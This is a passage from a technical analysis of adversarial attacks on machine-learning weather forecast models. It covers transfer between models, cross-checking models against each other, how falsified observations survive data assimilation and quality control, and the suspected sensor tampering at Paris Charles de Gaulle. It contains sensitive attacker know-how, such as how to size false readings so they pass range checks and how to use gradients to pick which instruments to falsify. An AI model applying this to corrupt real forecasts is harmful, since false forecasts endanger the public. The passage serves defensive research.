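There is less evidence from forecasting. In one set of results in *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting* (2026), standard attacks computed on a single surrogate raised the squared error of three other models by only 4 to 6% on average. But those models predict ordinary time series, with no global map for an attacker to exploit. The most relevant recent experiment used weather models, although its aim was to improve forecasts. In *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and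 Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, Vonich and Hakim (2026) optimised GraphCast's starting state. When they accepted only changes that also helped Pangu-Weather, the reduction in Pangu-Weather's error rose from 14% to 21%. An attacker could use a second model as a filter in the same way.

### Cross-checking one model with another

How well an attack transfers largely determines how useful it is to compare forecasts from several models. Suppose GenCast and GraphCast both predict 100 millimetres of rain for a city from the unaltered state. If the attack reduced rainfall by the averages in Ueyama and colleagues' experiment, GenCast would predict 5 millimetres and GraphCast 52. With the strongest guidance, GenCast would predict 15 millimetres and GraphCast 44.

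A forecaster who saw predictions of 5 and 52 millimetres would have good reason to investigate. If the perturbation hadn't transferred at all, the figures would be 5 and 100, and the disagreement would be even clearer. If it had transferred fully, both models would predict 5 millimetres, and their agreement would make the false forecast more convincing. The guided perturbations are harder to detect by comparing the two models than the attack is, because they remove more of GraphCast's rain and leave a smaller disagreement.

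Averaging the two forecasts would be a poor defence, because the average falls from 100 millimetres to about 29 in both cases. A rule that raises an alarm only if at least one model predicts extreme rain would also fail here, because even GraphCast's 52 millimetres is below the threshold. The centre has to compare the two forecasts and raise an alarm only when they disagree by more than they do on an ordinary day.

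Agreement between AI models also provides less independent confirmation than their number suggests. *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) compares ten of them and reports that, after one day, the errors of any two in the height of a mid-level pressure surface had an average correlation of 0.51. If the models are equally accurate, averaging M forecasts with error correlation r reduces the error variance as much as averaging this many independent ones:

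M / (1 + (M − 1)r)

For ten models, that is only 1.8. Much of the shared error comes from the unpredictability of the atmosphere, so it is weak evidence about attacks. But in the comparison, models built on graph networks had especially similar errors at fine scales, which suggests that GraphCast and AIFS would make a weaker cross-check than two models with different designs.

Some shared errors are systematic. *TaiJi* (2026) combines five forecast models, all of which moved tropical cyclones too slowly, leaving them 73 to 120 kilometres behind after four days. Because all five erred in the same direction, no weighted average of them could correct the error. An attack that exploited a weakness common to all five would pass a consensus check for the same reason.

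Pairing an AI model with a physics-based one doesn't guarantee much diversity either. *Value of Adding AI Weather Model Ensembles to a Multi-model Probabilistic Blend* (Sop Nkuiate, Evans and colleagues, 2026) combined temperature forecasts for sites in the United Kingdom. Blending the Met Office's regional ensemble with either of ECMWF's ensembles, one AI and one physics-based, worked better than blending the two ECMWF ensembles with each other, as their errors were not very diverse. The study measured everyday accuracy, but a centre choosing models for a cross-check could use the same kind of comparison to rule out pairs that usually fail together.

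An attacker who knows which models a centre compares can include all of them in the optimisation. If their checkpoints are public, this is a white-box attack on the whole group and no longer depends on transfer. In the linear example, suppose m models have the same robust radius r* and gradients of equal length at right angles to one another. A perturbation along the sum of the gradients affects each model 1/√m as much as a perturbation of the same size aimed at that model alone. A successful attack on all m models therefore needs a budget of √m r*, which is about 1.4 r* for two models and 2 r* for four.

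The GenCast attack's full budget was about 1.8 times what it needed to produce an extreme wind forecast. Four models with unrelated gradients would therefore be enough to stop an attack with that budget from misleading all of them at once. If the cosine between any two gradients were 0.2, it would take eight models, so adding public models makes the attack harder only gradually.

A model with private weights would be more useful in the comparison, because the attacker would have to rely on transfer again. A physics-based model would also be more useful, because its gradient takes much more work to compute, although Pu and colleagues' typhoon results show that some perturbations carry over to physics-based models too. Either model should preferably start from a different centre's analysis, because it receives the same perturbation if it starts from the altered analysis.

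## Initial conditions optimised on GraphCast and tried in Pangu-Weather

GraphCast and Pangu-Weather are less closely related than GenCast and GraphCast. Evidence on how well a perturbation carries over between the two models comes from research by the meteorologists P. Trent Vonich and Gregory Hakim into how far ahead the weather is predictable. They searched for small changes to GraphCast's starting state that would make its forecast more accurate, then ran Pangu-Weather from the altered state.

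The search uses the same gradient method as an attack, but the target forecast z is the weather that followed, taken from ERA5, so each step lowers the forecast error instead of raising it. Only GraphCast supplies gradients, so it is the surrogate model and Pangu-Weather is the target model. An attacker might choose the same arrangement for convenience because Pangu-Weather's official code runs forecasts but doesn't support automatic differentiation, as Vonich and Hakim point out.

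### One heatwave

Vonich and Hakim (2024), in *Predictability Limit of the 2021 Pacific Northwest Heatwave from Deep-Learning Sensitivity Analysis*, optimised GraphCast's initial conditions for the June 2021 heatwave. This cut the model's global error at ten days by about 85%. When they optimised for the Pacific Northwest alone, the error there fell by more than 90%.

Pangu-Weather's forecast improved by a similar amount when it started from the regionally optimised state. Vonich and Hakim concluded that model error was "an unimportant part of the perturbations". The gains also remained when they removed small-scale patterns from the perturbation, so the improvement did not depend on fine noise that only one network might respond to.

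The evidence about Pangu-Weather was weak because it came from one event and the study showed the result as maps, without an error statistic. In places the forecast was still 3 to 5°C too cool.

Miyawaki, Fei and colleagues (2025), in *On the robustness of AI model forecast skill and initial condition uncertainty*, then ran the optimised state in eight AI models, including GraphCast and Pangu-Weather, and found that accuracy varied widely. They also ran ensembles of 1,000 forecasts in NeuralGCM and found that more than one starting state led to an accurate long-range forecast. A state that produces a good forecast is therefore not necessarily closer to the truth, and they suggest that it may instead cancel some of the model's error. Their conference abstract gives no figures for individual models, so it doesn't show whether Pangu-Weather's result was typical or unusually good.

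### 732 start times

The larger study, *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2026), was first released in 2025 and revised in June 2026. It covers midnight and noon UTC on every day of 2020, a year outside GraphCast's training data. Vonich and Hakim used the one-degree version of GraphCast and its training loss, a weighted squared error over all variables, the whole globe and every six-hour step. Because gradients become hard to follow in long forecasts, they optimised a two-day forecast first, then lengthened it by three days at a time, up to 14 days.

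The method reduced GraphCast's error at ten days in every case. The reduction averaged 86% and ranged from 77% to 91%.

Pangu-Weather's forecasts improved much less. Its forecasts of the height of the 500-hectopascal pressure surface were better on average throughout the 14 days, but some were worse than those from the unaltered state. The average gain peaked at 21% on day four, when GraphCast's gain was 62%. The 62% is a fairer comparison than the 86%, because GraphCast's percentage gain is larger at longer lead times, but it may not be an exact match because it appears to cover all variables.

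Measured in halvings, as in the rain experiment, the error fell by 1.4 in GraphCast and 0.34 in Pangu-Weather, so about 24% of the effect carried over. The attack on GenCast kept 22% of its effect when tried on GraphCast, but the experiments differ so much that the similarity is probably a coincidence.

After the heatwave study, the perturbation seemed mainly to correct errors in the analysis. The larger sample suggests that it blends such corrections with adjustments specific to GraphCast. Gains in Pangu-Weather varied so widely from one start time to the next that a single event could easily have been misleading.

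### Correcting the analysis or cancelling a bias

A forecast can go wrong because it starts from the wrong state or because the model itself is imperfect. Write a for the error in the analysis, J for the Jacobian of the whole forecast, and b_G for the error GraphCast would make even from a perfect start. For small errors:

GraphCast's forecast error = J a + b_G

The optimiser sees only the sum. It chooses δ so that Jδ cancels as much of the sum as possible, whichever part the error comes from. Suppose it removes a fraction f of the total, and suppose Pangu-Weather responds to the perturbation exactly as GraphCast does. If b_P is Pangu-Weather's own model error, its forecast error becomes:

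(1 − f) J a + b_P − f b_G

The analysis error is smaller, as it should be in any good model. But the perturbation also compensates for GraphCast's bias, which Pangu-Weather may not have, and this adds an error of −f b_G.

Let A be the mean square of the analysis term J a, and B the mean square of each model's own error. If these errors are all unrelated, Pangu-Weather's mean squared error changes from A + B to:

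(1 − f)² A + (1 + f²) B

As the optimiser removes a larger fraction f of GraphCast's error term, Pangu-Weather's error falls until f = A/(A + B) and then rises again. If A and B are equal, removing half of GraphCast's error term lowers Pangu-Weather's mean squared error by 25%, but removing all of it brings no benefit. If B is larger than A, removing all of it makes Pangu-Weather worse. A would be large for a heatwave forecast whose error came mainly from a poor analysis, which might be why the first study looked so promising.

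The day-four results fit this simple model if A is about 0.87 B, so that the analysis and the forecast model contribute about equally to the error. The calculation is only illustrative, but it shows that the gain could drop from 62% to 21% even if both networks responded identically to the perturbation. The drop is therefore not good evidence that their gradients point in different directions. An attacker who wants to add a storm to Pangu-Weather's forecast needs to change the forecast, and the perturbation could change it as much as GraphCast's without making it more accurate.

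A successful transfer also does not prove that the correction brought the analysis closer to the truth. The whole correction would carry over if both models had the same bias, which is plausible because both were trained on ERA5.

The perturbations show signs of both kinds of correction. On average they strengthen the Hadley circulation, in which air rises near the equator and sinks in the subtropics. Vonich and Hakim cite weather-balloon measurements suggesting that ERA5 underestimates part of this circulation, so that change may well be a real improvement. But a map of how much the perturbations vary also shows a faint outline of GraphCast's internal mesh, which has no counterpart in the atmosphere.

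### What Pangu-Weather did not receive

Besides the models' different biases, Vonich and Hakim give three reasons for the smaller gain, all of which concern the conversion of the perturbation into Pangu-Weather's input:

- The optimiser can adjust both of GraphCast's input states, and with them how fast the weather is changing. Pangu-Weather accepts only one state, and half the optimised input is lost.
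- Pangu-Weather has no input for vertical wind or precipitation, so it can't use any changes to them.
- Converting the state from a one-degree grid to Pangu-Weather's finer one introduces errors, although the unaltered forecasts went through the same conversion.

The study doesn't measure how much each of these matters. An attacker could avoid some of the loss by optimising only the variables and the single input time that both models share. This might weaken the attack on GraphCast, but the perturbation would no longer depend on inputs that Pangu-Weather lacks.

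### Giving Pangu-Weather a veto

In November 2026, Vonich and Hakim tried to separate the two kinds of error. They repeated the earlier averages of 86% and 21% and added an experiment on 36 start dates in 2017.

They first held the starting state fixed and adjusted GraphCast's weights for each forecast. This reduced the loss over ten days by 76%, almost as much as the 79% from optimising the starting state. We therefore can't tell from an improved forecast whether the original error came from the starting state or the weights.

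They then optimised the starting state and the weights together. Shifting the balance from an equal penalty on both towards the starting state raised the altered state's benefit to GraphCast from 29% to 75%, but its benefit to Pangu-Weather only from 8% to 13%, so most of the extra improvement was specific to GraphCast.

In the final version, the optimiser kept a change to the starting state only if it improved the forecasts of both GraphCast and Pangu-Weather. If the change helped GraphCast alone, the optimiser adjusted GraphCast's weights instead. It accepted only 17% of proposed changes while working on a five-day forecast, and 10% when it moved on to ten days. The table shows how much the altered starting state alone reduced the error in 500-hectopascal height, summed over days one to ten. The last column compares the number of times the error halved in each model.

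| Optimisation | Error reduction, GraphCast | Error reduction, Pangu-Weather | Share of the effect carried over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the referee | 79% | 14% | 10% |
| With the referee | 31% | 21% | 64% |

The 21% here refers to the root mean square error over ten days, while the earlier 21% was for the mean squared error on day four, so the one does not confirm the other.

Using Pangu-Weather as a referee made the perturbation far less specific to GraphCast, but this doesn't show that model bias caused most of the original loss. This check would also have removed changes whose benefit depended on inputs that Pangu-Weather never receives. Because Pangu-Weather was used both to select the changes and to test them, the experiment can't show whether they would help a third model, which an attacker using two public models to prepare an attack on a private one would need to know.

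Part of the gain may come from stopping sooner. On half the dates, the ordinary optimisation would have given Pangu-Weather a better forecast than the refereed one if Vonich and Hakim had stopped it at the right moment. Running it past that point could make Pangu-Weather's forecast worse while GraphCast's kept improving, as the formula above predicts. The strongest attack on the surrogate may therefore not transfer best, and an attacker with no access to the target would have to guess when to stop.

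The 2026 study found useful starting states for forecasts of about a month, which Vonich and Hakim took as a sign that the atmosphere is predictable for that long. They have also become less confident about this, and now say they can't tell where a meaningful correction ends and overfitting to one particular sequence of weather begins.

### From better forecasts to false ones

In the 2026 study, Vonich and Hakim consider whether their method is an adversarial attack. They argue that it isn't, partly because attackers maximise a loss and their method minimises one. This distinction is weak, since an attacker who wants a particular false forecast also minimises the distance to it. Their better argument is that the optimised forecast has to match 56 consecutive states of the whole atmosphere, which leaves little room to exploit GraphCast's quirks. An attacker who wants a false storm over one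 city has more freedom to do so, because only a few values have to be right, and the perturbation might therefore transfer less well.

Optimising initial conditions towards the true outcome probably also helps them transfer, because a more accurate analysis should improve any good model's forecast. A perturbation designed to produce a false storm doesn't correct a real error, so it can transfer only if both models are sensitive to the same change.

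Hakim and Agrawal (2026), in *Gray Swan Factory*, did aim at a false outcome. They wanted to create plausible but unprecedented storms for planners and insurers to study. Starting from the state two days before Hurricane Fiona neared Nova Scotia in 2022, they used NeuralGCM's gradient to look for a perturbation that would bring the storm to the east coast of the United States. Leaving out a term that suppresses short-lived noise, they minimised:

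(h − g)² + α · (mean square of the temperature perturbation)

Here h is the forecast height of the 1,000-hectopascal surface at a point near the coast, g is a very low target value, and α sets the penalty for large perturbations.

The predicted storm turned west and deepened to 919 hectopascals, compared with 976 in the unaltered forecast and 940 for Hurricane Sandy in 2012. None of 1,000 forecasts with random perturbations of similar size came close. With α ten times larger, the storm deepened only to 950 hectopascals.

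Hakim and Agrawal optimised the perturbation on the 2.8-degree version of NeuralGCM. When they ran it in the 1.4-degree and 0.7-degree versions, the storm appeared within one coarse grid cell of the same place, with pressures of 927 and 929 hectopascals. A chosen false outcome can therefore carry over almost intact between closely related models. The three versions have separately trained neural networks but share a type of conventional solver, which may account for much of the agreement. Hakim and Agrawal leave tests in unrelated models to future work.

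The size and extent of the perturbations also make the experiment less comparable to an attack. Vonich and Hakim put no cap on δ and let it change every weather variable across the globe, at both input times. At the 850-hectopascal level, about 1.5 kilometres up, it typically changed the temperature by 0.33°C, which is comparable to the error in a real analysis. By the earlier estimate, the GenCast attack's limit allows only about 0.07°C. Among the transfer experiments on typhoons and hurricanes, the one by Pu and colleagues comes closer to an attacker's constraints, because they capped the perturbation's energy and confined it to the western Pacific and East Asia. For Typhoon Chanthu, the perturbation's effect after five days was only slightly smaller in the physics-based model than in FuXi. But Pu and colleagues did not aim for a particular false forecast.

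Vonich and Hakim found that the similarity between perturbations for different start times fell by about two-thirds once those times were 1 to 1.5 days apart. Adding the average of all 732 perturbations to each starting state lowered GraphCast's error by only 1 to 2%. That average changed the 850-hectopascal temperature by about 0.04°C, while individual perturbations varied around it by 0.33°C. Squaring the ratio of these two temperatures gives a typical cosine similarity of roughly 0.015 between perturbations for different dates. If attacks behave similarly, an attacker would have to compute a new perturbation for almost every forecast and would need a good estimate of that forecast's starting state.

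## Tampered observations and the assimilation step

Vonich and Hakim edited the gridded starting state directly, as the attackers in the earlier experiments did. Outsiders normally can't edit the starting state of an operational forecast. They are more likely to be able to tamper with a single instrument, and a suspected case at Paris Charles de Gaulle Airport became known in April 2026.

### The temperature spikes in Paris

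The temperature reading at the airport's automatic weather station suddenly rose by 4°C on the evening of 6 April and by 5°C on the evening of 15 April. Both spikes set the station's highest temperature of the day. According to Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026), the temperature on 15 April had already peaked at 18.8°C and begun to fall when it climbed from 16.9 to 21.9°C in 12 minutes, while the humidity dropped sharply. Météo-France, the national weather service, inspected the station and filed a complaint with the airport police for tampering with an automated data processing system. It told DL News that it based the complaint on "physical findings regarding one of our instruments" and an analysis of the sensor data.

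Polymarket, a website where people bet on real-world events, used this station to settle bets on Paris's daily high temperature. The contracts for the two days attracted about $1.4 million in total, each more than twice the usual volume. Euronews (2026) reports that one user made almost €30,000 on the first spike. An anonymous user collected $21,398 on the second, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The real-world consequences of gambling on the weather* (2026). On 19 April Polymarket switched to a station at another airport, Paris-Le Bourget.

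The spikes, the bets and the complaint are well established. The claim that someone heated the sensor to win money is still only an allegation, and an online rumour about a hair dryer is unverified. Police and court officials declined to comment in April, and no arrest or charge appears to have been made public since.

If someone did tamper with the sensor, they needed to know which station's readings were used to settle the bets, but they did not need to know anything about a forecasting model. The apparent aim was to falsify the record rather than a forecast. The readings may also have reached weather centres, but nobody seems to have reported an effect on a forecast.

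### How much of a false reading reaches the analysis

Someone who wants to change a forecast has to get the false reading through data assimilation. Write y for the observations, x_b for the short earlier forecast (the background) and A for the assimilation. The forecast is then:

F(A(y, x_b); θ)

A public checkpoint reveals F and θ but nothing about A, so public weights alone don't make the whole system white-box.

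ECMWF uses variational assimilation, which looks for the state x with the lowest value of a cost function:

C(x) = ½ (x − x_b)ᵀ B⁻¹ (x − x_b) + ½ (y − H(x))ᵀ R⁻¹ (y − H(x))

The first term penalises states far from the background, and the second penalises states that disagree with the observations. H calculates what each instrument would measure if x were the true state, for example the radiation reaching a satellite. B and R describe the expected errors of the background and the observations, so disagreeing with a more reliable source incurs a larger penalty. In ECMWF's version, 4D-Var, H also includes a run of the forecast model, so the system compares each observation with the state at the time of the measurement.

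For one temperature and one thermometer, with expected errors σ_b and σ_o, the cost is lowest at:

x_a = x_b + k(y − x_b), where k = σ_b² / (σ_b² + σ_o²)

If the reading is false by f, the analysis moves by kf. Suppose σ_b is 1°C and σ_o is 2°C, partly because one thermometer can't represent a whole grid cell. Then k is 0.2, and falsifying the reading by 5°C, the size of the second spike in Paris, would move the analysis by 1°C.

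Untampered thermometers nearby reduce the effect further. If N thermometers measure the same temperature and m of them are tampered with by the same offset, a fraction m/(N + 4) of that offset remains after assimilation, where 4 is the ratio σ_o²/σ_b².

| Thermometers | False ones | Share that survives | Effect of a false 5°C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 20% | 1.0°C |
| 10 | 1 | 7% | 0.4°C |
| 10 | 5 | 36% | 1.8°C |
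| 10 | 10 | 71% | 3.6°C |

In a full-size system, a matrix K, the Kalman gain, replaces k. *Using data assimilation tools to dissect GraphDOP* (Laloyaux, Alexe and colleagues, 2025) gives the correction to the background as K(y − Hx_b), so a change δy in the observations changes the analysis by about Kδy. To a first approximation, K depends on the observations' locations and expected accuracy, but not on their values. An attacker could therefore estimate the effect of a false reading without knowing what the other instruments will report.

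The matrix K also limits how the analysis can be changed. Someone who controls q readings can produce only combinations of q patterns, one for each reading. The background error matrix B makes these patterns smooth by spreading each correction over the surrounding area, and it also links temperature with wind and pressure. FABLE's perturbations, which raise one grid value and lower its neighbour, would be very hard to produce this way.

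If g is the gradient of the damage with respect to the analysis, the gradient with respect to the observations is Kᵀg. Meteorologists have calculated this quantity since about 2000 to measure how sensitive a forecast is to individual observations. It is a routine diagnostic for a weather centre, but an outsider would need K as well as the checkpoint to compute it.

### Quality control and repeated updates

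Weather centres' checks on incoming data would catch only some false readings. A range check might reject any reading more than three standard deviations from the background. In the thermometer example, the difference between reading and background normally has a standard deviation of √(1² + 2²), or 2.2°C, so the limit would be 6.7°C and a false rise of 5°C would pass. A check on the rate of change would be more likely to catch a jump of 5°C in 12 minutes, though not a slower rise.

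The range check limits how far one reading can move the analysis. If the background is correct, a reading that passes can shift the analysis by at most 3σ_b√k, or 1.3°C in this example. A thermometer with an expected error of only 0.5°C would face a stricter limit of 3.4°C from the background, but the system would give its readings more weight, so a reading at that limit would shift the analysis by 2.7°C. Tampering with the most accurate instruments can therefore do the most harm, even though the centre checks them more strictly.

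The next update brings new observations, which pull the analysis back towards the truth. If one of ten thermometers has been tampered with, the first update after the tampering stops removes 71% of the false change, and two updates remove 92%. If the tampering continues, the error grows from 0.4°C to at most 0.5°C, assuming that the forecast between updates neither amplifies nor damps it.

As Imgrund and colleagues suggest, persistent tampering can help the attacker, but in this example it helps mainly where there are few observations. With a single thermometer, a constant error of 5°C moves the analysis by 1°C after one update, 3.4°C after five and eventually the full 5°C. The false reading also looks less suspicious as the background drifts towards it. This approach is harder to use on satellite data, because centres estimate steady biases in the data and subtract them.

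An attacker also cannot create a false storm with a constant offset alone. AIFS runs four times a day, so the attacker would have to keep the storm in most of the eight forecasts issued in the last two days, using a different perturbation nearly every time.

### Which parts of the assimilation are public

ECMWF publishes detailed documentation of its assimilation method and the observations it uses, but OpenIFS, the version of its physics-based model that it releases to outside researchers, has traditionally not included the assimilation system. NOAA is more open, having developed GSI, its long-serving assimilation software, in a public repository. It also posts many of the observations it assimilates, though not those whose owners restrict access.

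Subtracting the preceding short forecast from a published analysis also shows roughly how the observations changed the background. An attacker could use many such differences to estimate parts of K, but would still not know in advance exactly which observations the centre will accept, or the current estimate of the background error, which can change with the weather.

An attacker targeting AIFS would therefore have white-box knowledge of the forecast model but grey-box knowledge of the assimilation. They could build a substitute assimilation system from public software and use it to compute false observations, but this would again be a transfer attack. Even with the exact AIFS weights, an error in their estimate of the gain matrix K would change the pattern that reaches the analysis.

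### Testing the case for skipping assimilation

Imgrund and colleagues defend their shortcut of changing the analysis instead of the observations on three grounds. They say their noise limit is conservative and reflects what one satellite could do. They argue that their detection test assumed a far stronger defender than any real one. They also expect AI models to take over assimilation soon, which would let an attacker compute gradients for individual observations.

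The first argument relies partly on coverage, since satellites provide about 90% of assimilated data and a single polar-orbiting satellite can observe the whole globe. But the attack adjusts around 80 values at each point, including wind and temperature at 13 levels. Many weather satellites measure radiation that depends on temperature and moisture through a deep layer of air. Assimilation can infer wind from the movement of moisture, so false radiation readings could change the wind too, but they could not change each value independently. The noise limit restricts only the size of the perturbation, so a perturbation within the limit may still have a pattern that one satellite could not produce.

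The size is a problem as well. Suppose that N equally accurate satellites measure the same quantity, and that together they get half the weight in the analysis, with the background getting the other half. This split is close to the best case for the attacker. One satellite then has a weight of 1/(2N). By the larger reading of the GenCast budget, which the evidence favours, the attack's full perturbation is about 7% of the background error σ_b. To produce it, the satellite's readings would have to be false by:

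0.07 σ_b × 2N = 0.14 N σ_b

For 100 satellites, that is 14 times the background error. The table shows how much this would widen the spread of the differences between the satellite's readings and the background. The 4% column is for the smaller perturbation that was enough, on average, to produce a forecast of extreme wind.

| Satellites sharing the weight | Perturbation of 4% of σ_b | Perturbation of 7% of σ_b |
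|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3% more spread | 9% more spread |
| 100 | 28% more spread | 71% more spread |

With about 100 satellites, as the paper assumes (second row), a perturbation that adds only 0.25% to the noise in the analysis would add 71% to the spread in one satellite's data. Laloyaux and colleagues note that many weather centres monitor these differences to find faulty instruments. The detection test used only the finished analysis, after the false data had mixed with everything else, so its defender was weaker in this respect than a real weather centre. A centre could end the attack without suspecting one if it stopped using the satellite because it appeared faulty.

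The calculation is crude. Satellites differ in accuracy, and far fewer than 100 observe the same quantity at the same place within 12 hours, so the first row may be closer to reality. A satellite also takes many readings that affect each grid value, so the attacker could change each reading by less relative to its error. A 3% increase might pass for ordinary ageing of an instrument. Still, the calculation shows that a perturbation that is nearly invisible in the analysis can be fairly obvious in the data that produced it.

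### Models that forecast directly from observations

The third argument is stronger, because some AI models already do without a separate assimilation system. *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting* (2026) describes the three parts of Aardvark Weather. An encoder turns satellite, station, ship and balloon measurements into a gridded analysis, a processor moves that state forward in time, and a decoder produces forecasts for individual weather stations. GraphDOP, the model behind ECMWF's AI-DOP prototype, has a similar structure and takes in 12 hours of observations, according to ECMWF's newsletter.

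GraphDOP's encoder does much of the work of K, but it is a neural network, so standard software can carry the gradient back through it to each measurement. Suppose an attacker controls a set S of readings and can change them by a total Euclidean size of ε. Write g_S for the part of the gradient that belongs to those readings. To a first approximation, the worst-case damage is:

W_S(ε) = ε |g_S|

An attacker would need K to calculate the same quantity for a conventional system, but an attacker who has GraphDOP's weights can calculate it with one backward pass through the model.

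Laloyaux and colleagues have already calculated such gradients to understand the model. They used a reduced version of GraphDOP, with about 58 million trainable parameters, and ran the diagnostics on a single graphics processor. They mapped how much each reading from one channel of a satellite instrument influenced a 12-hour temperature forecast at Kerguelen, an island in the southern Indian Ocean. The most influential readings lay to the west, where the island's weather usually comes from.

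They also traced a forecast of surface pressure in Ireland during a storm in November 2022. For a forecast one day ahead, the most important humidity readings lay just west of Ireland, near the storm. For forecasts two or three days ahead, they lay further west, around several low-pressure systems. An attacker could use the same maps to choose which readings to falsify, depending on how far ahead the false forecast had to be.

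A second diagnostic estimates how much each observation raised or lowered the forecast error. It multiplies the gradient by the difference between the observation and what GraphDOP had predicted for it 12 hours earlier. In the global average, channels of a microwave instrument sensitive to humidity and the surface had particularly large effects. Surface pressure readings from remote places, such as the oceans, mattered more than those from Europe and the United States, which have many more stations. This fits the thermometer example, in which a false reading has the most influence when it has few neighbours.

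Weather balloons had slightly more influence than satellites on one-day temperature forecasts around the Antarctic coast, but satellites had much more influence on four-day forecasts. A satellite would therefore be the better target for an attacker trying to change a longer forecast there, though tampering with a balloon might be enough to change the next day's.

These gradients describe the effect of very small changes, so they don't show how much damage an attacker could do with larger changes that still pass unnoticed. Laloyaux and colleagues found that the estimated effect of a wind reading fell again when the reading was very far from the prediction. The network may have learned to discount outliers, although nobody trained it to resist deliberate tampering. An attacker who made small changes to many readings would avoid that protection.

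The same calculation could help defenders. Laloyaux and colleagues propose using it for quality control, by flagging observations that increase the forecast error. However, it can only be run once the actual weather is known, so it could identify a harmful instrument in time for later forecasts but not for the first one. Mahendran and colleagues see a related benefit in models like GraphDOP, because their forecasts can be explained directly in terms of measurements instead of an intermediate grid.

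Observation-based models are getting closer to regular use. *AI-DOP* (Boucher) reports that ECMWF has begun work on a real-time system that could support operational forecasts. *AI-Direct Observation Prediction* (Boucher, Alexe and colleagues, April 2026) presents forecasts from analyses and forecasts from observations as two parallel, complementary streams. ECMWF has also trained AIFS-DOP, a version of AIFS, directly on observations, according to *Machine learning opens new possibilities for global atmospheric reanalysis* (Meteorological Technology International). Tampered observations would enter both streams, so comparing the two forecasts would reveal the tampering only if the systems responded to it differently.

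No one appears to have published an attack on an observation-based weather model. The closest test in 2026 came from *Skillful high-resolution weather forecasting independent of physical models*, which randomly withheld 30% or 50% of the weather stations from ObsCast, a regional model, and left its other inputs unchanged. The forecasts became modestly worse over 18 hours but remained well ahead of those from HRRR, NOAA's physics-based regional model. However, the researchers scored these forecasts against ObsCast's own analysis, which isn't an independent measure of the truth.

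The result is reassuring about power cuts and late reports, but it is weak evidence about tampering. If five of the ten thermometers in the earlier example stop reporting, the analysis becomes less certain but not biased towards warm or cold. If the same five read 5°C too high, the analysis becomes 1.8°C too warm. Choosing stations at random also measures only the average effect, while an attacker would choose the stations with the largest gradients. Researchers could use ObsCast to test tampering by shifting a few stations' readings in the direction of the gradient, within the limits of ordinary quality control, and comparing the damage with that from random changes of the same size.
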